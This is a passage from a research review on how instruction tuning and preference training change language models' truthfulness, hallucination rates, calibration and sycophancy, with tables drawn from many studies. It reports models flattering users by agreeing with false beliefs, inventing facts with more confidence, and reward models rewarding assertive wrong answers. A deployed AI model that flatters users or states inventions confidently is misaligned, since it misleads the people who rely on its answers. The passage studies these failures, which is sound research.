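Model size can't fully explain why truthfulness scores fell in Li and colleagues' models but rose in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models. Size may affect how much a model gains, since the smallest InstructGPT model was the one that failed to improve on TruthfulQA. But OLMo 2 1B is smaller than any model Li and colleagues tested, and its score rose at both the DPO and the final stage. Li and colleagues, whose models all had 7 billion parameters or fewer, expected larger models to show similar declines, but the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 scores don't support that for truthfulness.

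Anthropic's comparisons alone aren't the cause either. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO on a single SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, with 14 different preference datasets. Five of their results, including the starting point, are below. The instruction-following score averages IFEval and two versions of AlpacaEval, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

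| Preference data | TruthfulQA | Instruction-following | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| Anthropic comparisons | 65.6 | 45.4 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 67.4 | 44.6 | 55.7 |
| UltraFeedback, scored by aspect | 69.3 | 52.8 | 55.3 |

Training on Anthropic's preference data raised the TruthfulQA score by 9 points when it followed a different group's SFT. PPO on a smaller sample of the same data also raised the score, but only to 58.0. The most likely explanation for the fall in Li and colleagues' study is therefore their SFT step, which trained the model to imitate Anthropic's preferred replies. SFT on other examples can raise the score, as Tülu 2's did, from 32.7 to 56.6.

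The table also shows that preference data can improve helpfulness much more than truthfulness, or the reverse. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two answers, improved instruction-following by 6.5 points and TruthfulQA by 0.1. Votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had nearly the opposite effect. Only UltraFeedback, in which a model scores several qualities of each answer separately, improved both by more than 8 points. OLMo 2 used similar preference data, for which GPT-4o rated answers on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the four ratings were then averaged. Truthfulness and honesty make up half of that average, so OLMo 2's TruthfulQA gains aren't a by-product of asking for helpful answers.

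*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports a similar spread for OLMo 2 7B. After DPO on each of five public datasets, TruthfulQA rose from 48.6 to between 50.2 and 56.0, while MMLU stayed within about half a point. But in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8%.

The tests also differ. Li and colleagues' models had to state their choice without any worked examples, so a small model could get a question wrong by mishandling the format. The Ai2 models were given six examples and didn't have to state a choice, because MC2 is calculated directly from their probabilities.

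A model that gives true answers most of the probability on most questions can improve its MC2 score just by becoming more confident. Suppose the true answers to a question hold 60% of the probability. If training doubles the model's log-odds, they will hold 69%, although the model's top-ranked answer is the same as before. Where the true answers held 40%, they would drop to 31%.

That can't explain everything, because free-form answers improved too. In *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first generation, DPO raised the share of true and informative free-form answers on TruthfulQA from 41.2% to 52.0%, and the AlpacaEval win rate from 57.0% to 69.3%. The MMLU score fell from 47.3 to 46.1. Free-form answers need a grader, though, and the automatic grader OpenAI used for InstructGPT overrated hedged answers.

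### Misconceptions and invented facts

Preference tuning can steer a model away from the popular myths in TruthfulQA without adding to its knowledge, and this seems to have happened with Anthropic's early assistant. A model that never learned where a minor politician was born can only guess or decline to answer.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) shows that TruthfulQA detects little of such guessing. The researchers removed from a set of SFT answers every claim that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, couldn't consistently recall. Training on the filtered answers instead of the originals raised claim precision in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, and the model refused much more often. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 54.4 to 55.5. Another way of filtering the answers also made biographies more precise, but slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score.

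A TruthfulQA gain is therefore good evidence that a model repeats fewer myths, but poor evidence that it invents fewer names, dates or citations.

### Longer answers after each stage

Becker and colleagues also tested the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on long answers, which comes closer to measuring how often a model makes things up. They asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and checked each claim against the person's page. They also used WildHalu, a test that covers 500 entities in fields such as computing and finance, and checked those answers against Google Search results. About half of the WildHalu entities have no Wikipedia page. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

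| | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: declined | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Biographies: supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Biographies: unsupported claims | about 10,500 | about 6,200 | about 4,500 |
| Biographies: claim precision | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| WildHalu: declined | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| WildHalu: supported claims | 6,939 | 7,566 | 7,235 |
| WildHalu: unsupported claims | about 2,000 | about 2,300 | about 2,000 |
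| WildHalu: claim precision | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

DPO cut the total number of unsupported claims in the biographies by about 40%, the opposite of the pattern that Lin, Gao and colleagues reported in 2024 for the usual training sequence. Most of the cut came because the model declined to write biographies more often. The SFT model wrote 491 and the DPO model wrote 300, both with about 21 unsupported claims per biography. The 300 contained more true claims than the 491, so the model became more informative about the people it described. But these were presumably the better-known people, which would raise precision even if DPO added no factual knowledge.

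On WildHalu, where the model rarely declined to answer, DPO increased the number of unsupported claims by about 17% and slightly lowered precision. The same step nearly doubled the model's AlpacaEval win rate, from 21.8% to 43.3%.

Olmo 3 may have learned to decline from the models that supplied its preference data. For many of the preference pairs, the developers assumed that a large model, Qwen3 32B, would answer better than a related model with 0.6 billion parameters, so they labelled the large model's answer as preferred and the small model's as rejected without anyone judging either. A third Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, declined to write 243 of the 500 biographies in Becker and colleagues' test. If the large model also tends to decline where the small one invents, the pairs would teach Olmo 3 to decline too.

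The developers also dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, because preferred answers tended to be much longer. Without that limit, the DPO model would probably have written longer answers and made more unsupported claims. Even with the limit, the DPO stage more than doubled the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

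### More confidence in wrong answers

A model's confidence can change even when its PopQA score stays flat. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3 8B on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA after each training stage. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words in each answer, and counted the answers with at least 95% confidence.

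| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right, share of all questions | 6.5% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 24.6% |
| Confident and wrong, number of answers | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Wrong answers as a share of confident ones | 4% | 8% | 12% | 13% |

In a well-calibrated model, the last row would never exceed 5%. SFT raised it above that before any preference judgements were used, and the final stage, which based its rewards on checking answers, raised it further. The preference stage more than doubled the number of confident errors, while PopQA accuracy stayed at 29.3%.

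Huang and colleagues blame the form of the DPO loss. It keeps falling however wide the gap between the preferred and rejected answers gets, so training can keep sharpening the model's probabilities whether or not it can answer correctly. Confident errors rose much more in a second model, Zephyr, from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO, but its answers also became about three times as long, which makes the two counts hard to compare. Tülu 3's answers stayed at around three tokens.

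Two of the paper's tables contradict each other on whether instruction-tuned models are more or less accurate than their base models, so its results call for some caution. If the Tülu 3 counts are right, software that accepts any answer above 95% confidence would let through about three times as large a share of errors with the DPO model as with the base model.

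## FLAME: how standard tuning made biographies less accurate

DPO made Olmo 3's biographies more precise, mostly because the model learned to decline when asked about obscure people. A model that doesn't learn to decline can become less precise. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, a base model Meta released in 2023, with standard SFT and then DPO. The DPO model beat the SFT model in 72.9% of comparisons, but biographies became less precise after SFT and again after DPO.

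### Scores after each stage

The SFT data consisted of 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, plus 1,630 examples that taught the model to score answers out of five. For DPO, the SFT model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction became a preference pair, so no person judged the pairs.

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness as the win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. They measured accuracy with FActScore on biographies of 183 people, leaving out the metric's usual penalty for short answers.

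| | Base | SFT | SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against SFT + DPO | – | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| Claim precision | 53.1% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| True claims per biography | 15.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| False claims per biography | 13.5 | 26.8 | 35.0 |
| Length (apparently in characters) | – | 1,221 | 1,494 |

SFT accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 points lost, and it also caused most of the fall in Li and colleagues' truthfulness test. The comparison with the base model is imperfect, though, because that model's prompt included five sample biographies, which presumably influenced how much it wrote, while the tuned models were given only the request.

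The 2.4-point drop at the DPO stage is small for a test of 183 people, and the paper gives no margins of error. The rise in false claims, from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography, is more convincing.

DPO raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6% on the 241 AlpacaEval instructions that call for facts, but lowered it from 54.4% to 52.9% on FAVA, a mixed set of 141 knowledge questions. The number of false claims per answer rose on both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had carefully checked whether FActScore works well outside biographies, so these two results are less reliable than the biography scores.

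Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own tuned version of the same base model, shows a larger gap. It beat the DPO model in 66.2% of comparisons, but only 33.2% of the claims in its biographies were correct, and each biography averaged 43.6 false claims. Meta trained it with RLHF on proprietary data, so the problem isn't limited to models that score their own answers.

### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

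Lin and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to SFT answers that contain facts the base model never learned. John Schulman made this argument in a 2023 talk, reported by the news site The Decoder. In his example, the training data includes the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". This teaches the model to answer from memory if it already has that fact, and to make up a title if it doesn't. The person who writes the answer can't tell which will happen, because that depends on what the base model has already learned.

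Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains the second case. The model may memorise the pair, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises from the pair instead, it learns to make things up. He thinks reinforcement learning should avoid this because the model produces its own answers and its inventions will usually score badly, but that only works if the scorer detects them.

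Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since ChatGPT has more facts to draw on. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) tested this and found that a small model gave more wrong answers after training on a larger model's data than after training on its own.

*FLAME* used the same idea in a pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B. The researchers had the base model write biographies of about 500 people, first from memory and then with Wikipedia passages. They trained the model separately on each set and tested the resulting models by having them write biographies of 183 other people.

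| | Claim precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with Wikipedia | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies with Wikipedia | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, more accurate memory biography preferred | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, Wikipedia biography preferred to memory | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

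The SFT model trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate, though only by 2.2 points. Precision fell much further with DPO, to 23.5%, although the preferred biographies were far more accurate on average than the rejected ones. The model probably couldn't learn the facts that set the Wikipedia biographies apart and instead learned to include more details of the same kind. Preference tuning can therefore make a model state more falsehoods even when the preferred answers are more accurate.

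Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a more general account. When a model can't work out the right answers to its unfamiliar training examples, it can still lower its loss by finding the one spread of answers that fits them best as a group:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

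Here $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. $P$ doesn't depend on the question, so Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". They predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

To test this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions drifted towards the same even split, whatever the right answer was. On familiar ones, it still favoured the right answer.

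The TriviaQA version is closer to how people use assistants. One model trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model trained on "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and it declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and it declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones. So developers have to attach the "I don't know" answers to questions the model can't answer, rather than just add them to the training data.

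Reward models have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues built two on Llama 2 7B, training one on answers from GPT-3.5 and the other on Llama 2 7B's own answers. FActScore supplied the labels, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. GPT-3.5's answers included true facts that the first reward model could not recognise, so it learned that unfamiliar material often deserves a high score. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the second model, which Kang and colleagues call a conservative reward model, learned to score such material low.

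| Share of facts that are true | SFT | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward gave about as many true facts as the standard one and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet series, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative-reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. These were single-task models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a general assistant would keep its other skills.

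### Forgetting facts the model did know

Training on unfamiliar examples can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, on short questions about places, people and works. They sampled repeated answers to each question, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained the model on equal-sized datasets with varying shares of unknown facts.

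The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, its accuracy on new questions fell, roughly in a straight line:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N$ is the number of training examples of each kind that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and learning the unknown half as well lowers its score to 36.4%.

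The damage was worst when the base model knew none of the training facts. After 50 passes, the resulting model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions the base model had reliably answered, compared with 98.4% for a model trained only on reliably known facts. Stopping after five to ten passes or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It stayed at 96% when they left those facts out.

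They then invented places and assigned them to real countries, giving some plausible names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After training on a million facts about places with plausible names, the model's accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points. Names that mixed the two styles caused a drop in between, and the closer a name's internal representation was to those of real cities, the more the model forgot.

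Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a memory in which similar subjects share storage. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The learning rate is $\eta$, each $u$ is the vector for an answer ($\bar{u}$ is the average over what the model currently predicts), and each $k$ is the vector for a subject. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are similar. The push is weak if the new subject is a random identifier, because its vector has little in common with Milan's.

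They think these results are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account like Schulman's, since the model learned to answer the same number of unknown questions in both conditions. That seems too strong, because they tested only facts the model had known, whereas Schulman was worried about questions it can't answer. A model could also learn to invent countries for strings like Loc_fcfb46ee without doing the same for real towns. More likely, there are two separate harms, and one set of training examples can cause both.

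Forgetting turned out to be fairly easy to prevent. In self-distillation, the researchers freeze a copy of the model after one pass over known facts and penalise later departures from its predictions, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real instruction-tuning dataset, the results were:

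| | AlpacaEval preference | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |

Ordinary SFT made the answers much more popular and slightly less accurate, and self-distillation improved both.

Forgetting probably explains less of the result for Llama 2 70B. The batch size and number of steps that Lin and colleagues report imply that its SFT stage made only about three passes over the data. In Gekhman's experiments, unknown examples did little harm that early in training, although the two models and learning rates aren't comparable. The biographies fit better with the explanation that the model learned to write in more detail than its knowledge supports, as Kang's models did.

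### A reward for length and detail

At the DPO stage, the model generated its own training answers, so unfamiliar facts are a less obvious cause. Lin and colleagues point to the reward instead. The model scored its answers against a rubric that gives points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation, and being engaging and reflecting expert knowledge. The rubric mentions using knowledge from web search "as necessary", but the model had no search tool, and none of the points require the facts to be correct. A longer answer can more easily cover the question and sound expert.

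Answers got longer on every test. On AlpacaEval, the average length rose 64%, from 897 to 1,470. FLAME doesn't appear to correct its win rates for length, so some of the 72.9% win rate may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers.

One of the paper's example prompts is a request for famous actors who started on Broadway. The SFT model gave a bare list of names, which included Meryl Streep and later got stuck repeating John Cusack and a few other Johns. The DPO model wrote a short entry for each actor. It correctly said that Streep made her Broadway debut in 1975 in *Trelawny of the "Wells"*, but it also said that she had won three Tony Awards, when she has won none. Most readers would prefer the DPO model's answer, but the SFT model avoided the Tony error because its list didn't mention awards.

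The biography counts fit this explanation. DPO made biographies 22% longer and raised the number of claims by 24%, so the density of claims barely changed. It added a net 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so only about 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 44% of the SFT model's claims. When Zhao and colleagues varied only the requested length, they also found that a model uses its reliable facts first.

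SFT had a similar effect. Compared with the base model, it added 5.8 true claims and 13.3 false ones, so about 30% of the added claims were again true. Length may account for much of the drop in accuracy that the paper attributes to unfamiliar facts. Nobody compared the models at equal length, which would have helped separate the two causes.

### What FLAME changes

FLAME treats instructions that need facts differently from the rest. The SFT model first sorts the 3,200 instructions and classifies 1,013 as factual. For each of these, the researchers discard the human answer and have the base model write ten answers, using five similar instructions and their human answers as examples. The model thus learns the format from people but trains only on facts it could produce itself. Other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers.

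In the DPO stage, a second reward model splits each answer to a factual instruction into claims and checks them against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of supported claims form an extra preference pair, unless their helpfulness scores differ by more than half a point. Training samples equally from 18,603 ordinary pairs and 4,211 factual ones.

The published results are below; other researchers tried to reproduce the method in 2026.

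| | Win rate against standard | Claim precision, biographies | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT + DPO | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Standard SFT + factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Standard SFT + FLAME's DPO | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME's SFT + standard DPO | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| FLAME (both changes) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

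FLAME scored 5.6 points higher than the standard process and won 51.2% of 805 comparisons against it. That win rate is too close to 50% to show a difference, so accuracy improved with no measurable loss in helpfulness. Precision also rose by 7.1 points on the factual AlpacaEval instructions and by 6.0 on FAVA.

Most of the gain on biographies came from the SFT change, which added 4.0 points without any factual pairs. Training on factual pairs alone made the model more accurate but less helpful. Even in the full method, DPO lowered precision from the 49.5% scored by FLAME's SFT model. No tuned version matched the base model's 53.1%.

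The factual reward model was crude. Its ranking of answers by number of errors correlated with people's ranking at only 0.34. It also checked sentences such as "Of course", which state no facts, and this may have made its scores less accurate. When Lin and colleagues made it skip such sentences, the biographies contained more claims, but a smaller share of them, 42.9%, were correct. They attribute this to mistakes by the classifier that picked which sentences to check.

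FLAME's answers still contain many errors. In the paper's example biographies of the actress Marianne McAndrew, the SFT, DPO and FLAME models all gave the wrong year for her best-known film, *Hello, Dolly!*, which came out in 1969.

### More true facts and more false ones

The DPO model's biographies had lower precision, but they were longer and contained more true claims. Whether they were better overall depends on how much harm a false claim does relative to the value of a true one. The last column below gives the ratio of harm to value at which the longer answers stop being worthwhile.

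| Change from SFT to SFT + DPO | True claims | False claims | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +3.5 | +8.2 | 0.4 |
| AlpacaEval, factual instructions | +6.2 | +5.6 | 1.1 |
| FAVA | +6.9 | +1.0 | 6.9 |

The objection is convincing for FAVA. Although average precision fell slightly, the longer answers are better overall unless a false claim does about seven times as much harm as a true one does good. For biographies, the longer answers are better only if a false claim does less than half as much harm as a true one does good. The counts also treat every claim alike, so a person's profession counts no more than the year of a minor award.

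FLAME's results also weaken the objection. On all three tests, the model trained with FLAME made more true claims and fewer false ones than the standard model, so the standard model could have avoided many of its errors without being less informative.

Llama 2 Chat won about two thirds of all AlpacaEval comparisons, and extra true facts don't seem to explain the judge's preference for it either. On the factual instructions, it made slightly fewer true claims than the standard DPO model (22.3 against 22.9) and more false ones (36.4 against 34.6). However, many of its wins may have come from the 564 instructions that don't call for facts.

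## What raters, reward models and user ratings reward

In the standard process that *FLAME* tested, a model scored its own answers with a rubric that gave no points for correctness. Human raters can mark an answer down for a false statement only if they notice it. In one experiment, for every five ordinary answers that careful checkers marked wrong, crowdworkers marked about one, and they missed even more when the answers sounded confident. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, and user ratings of a finished product can favour agreement over accuracy.

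### How many errors raters notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimates how much each of ten kinds of fault lowers the overall score people give a text. Crowdworkers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models, for these faults. A separate group scored each text overall from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

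Raters may mind errors less than refusals, or they may miss most of the errors. A second experiment, with 1,500 new answers, suggests that they miss them. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious in some answers and assertive in others. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

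| Tone of the answers | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there, so a developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have picked the wrong tone.

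The last column is only a rough catch rate, since some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms. The researchers' percentages are also consistent with very small counts of about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. With counts this small, the difference in accuracy between the assertive and cautious answers may be due to chance. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

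The crowdworkers probably worked too fast to check much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of fault in each answer. When the researchers deliberately showed them an answer to a different question, they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, although they were supposed to judge the facts regardless of the request.

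Overall scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), and the cautious answers scored worst. Their low scores were partly deserved, because the cautious instruction told the models to respond as if they didn't know the topic, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Even so, training on these scores would push a model towards an assertive tone, in which raters catch the fewest errors.

### Agreement with the user

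Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the user states a false belief, a sycophantic answer repeats it, so sycophancy can directly increase the number of false statements.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well raters resist such answers. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and for each one prepared three replies to a user who believed it. The first was a bare disagreement, such as "I don't think that's right." The second was a paragraph explaining the mistake. The third was a persuasive paragraph that agreed with the user. To produce it, they told a model to deceive people, sampled 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

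The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher than the bare disagreement for 95% of the misconceptions. That figure probably overstates how much agreement itself raises the score, because the bare disagreement was also only one line long and explained nothing. The full correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

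Five crowdworkers then compared the two paragraphs for each misconception, without looking anything up. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's mistaken belief, so a user who holds the belief may well do worse. But some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, and a rater who sides with the user on those isn't necessarily wrong.

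Ordinary preference data contains few answers as polished and deceptive as these. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often the preferred answer in three real datasets was the more agreeable one. They used Gemini 3 Flash to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

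| Preference data | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic comparisons | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference is harmless, because agreeing with a user who is right is accurate. In the Anthropic data, the gap was far smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because its voters are ordinary users picking the answer they like. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared answers chosen to reflect diverse values and showed hardly any preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models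 learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

Even a weak preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the Anthropic comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(35.5/24.9) \approx 0.35$ under the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal model's odds of giving the more agreeable answer are $e^{3.5}$, or roughly 35, times the SFT model's odds. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives a factor of only 2.7. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and some agreeable answers surely won for other reasons, such as being better written.

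Measurements of real training give mixed evidence on whether it increases sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But both behaviors were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed. When the researchers instead drew up to 32 answers from a different model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, and notes that researchers often can't tell whether the reward, the training algorithm or the combination is responsible.

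### Reward models and confidence

A reward model can learn raters' preference for confident answers and apply it to millions of answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by taking two copies of the same answer and adding a line to each that stated the model's confidence on a ten-point scale. One copy got a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other got one from 0 to 3. The two reward models they examined most closely consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether the original dataset had labelled the answer preferred or rejected. When the rejected answer had the high confidence score and the preferred answer had the low one, the models gave the rejected answer the higher reward much more often than before the scores were added.

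Few real answers end with a confidence score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested more natural wording, comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. It is reasonable to score a direct correct answer above a hedged one, but if a reward model also scores wrong answers higher when they are unhedged, it gives the assistant no incentive to hedge.

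*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes this penalty to the people who label preference data, citing studies in which human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. If so, collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove the penalty.

Fein and colleagues could remove much of it without new labels. They averaged the reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading an answer) over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as the direction $p$ that represents hedging. Then they subtracted that direction from the activations $h$ before the model computed its score:

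$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

After this change, each reward model tended to score the direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher where it had ranked them incorrectly. The scores evidently contained some usable information about the models' uncertainty, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden.

Even without any hedging, reward models are worse at judging facts than at judging whether an answer is on topic. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, gave reward models four answers to each prompt, only one of them acceptable, so guessing would score 25%. The results for the model with the highest overall score were:

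| Skill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Staying on topic ("focus") | 98.4% |
| Safety | 96.7% |
| Factuality | 84.6% |
| Mathematics | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | 66.3% |

The reward model picked the wrong answer almost ten times as often on factuality as on focus. It had even more trouble checking whether an answer followed an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". Following instructions is part of helpfulness, so it is too simple to say that reward models can judge helpfulness but not truth.

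The factuality score may also overstate how well reward models detect errors. Malik and colleagues told some language models to insert subtle errors into their answers, and kept an answer only if two other language models agreed on whether it was accurate. An answer was therefore dropped if one of the two missed its error, and would have counted as accurate if both did.

### Calibration after tuning

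If training rewards confidence regardless of accuracy, calibration should get worse. OpenAI's 2023 calibration curves for GPT-4 are consistent with this. On part of the MMLU test, the base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, but the match was much worse after post-training, which includes all training after pretraining. GPT-4's TruthfulQA score still rose considerably over the same training.

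The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found the same pattern on MMLU in six newer open models. The table compares each base model with its tuned version, used in the normal chat format.

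| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 → 42.1 |
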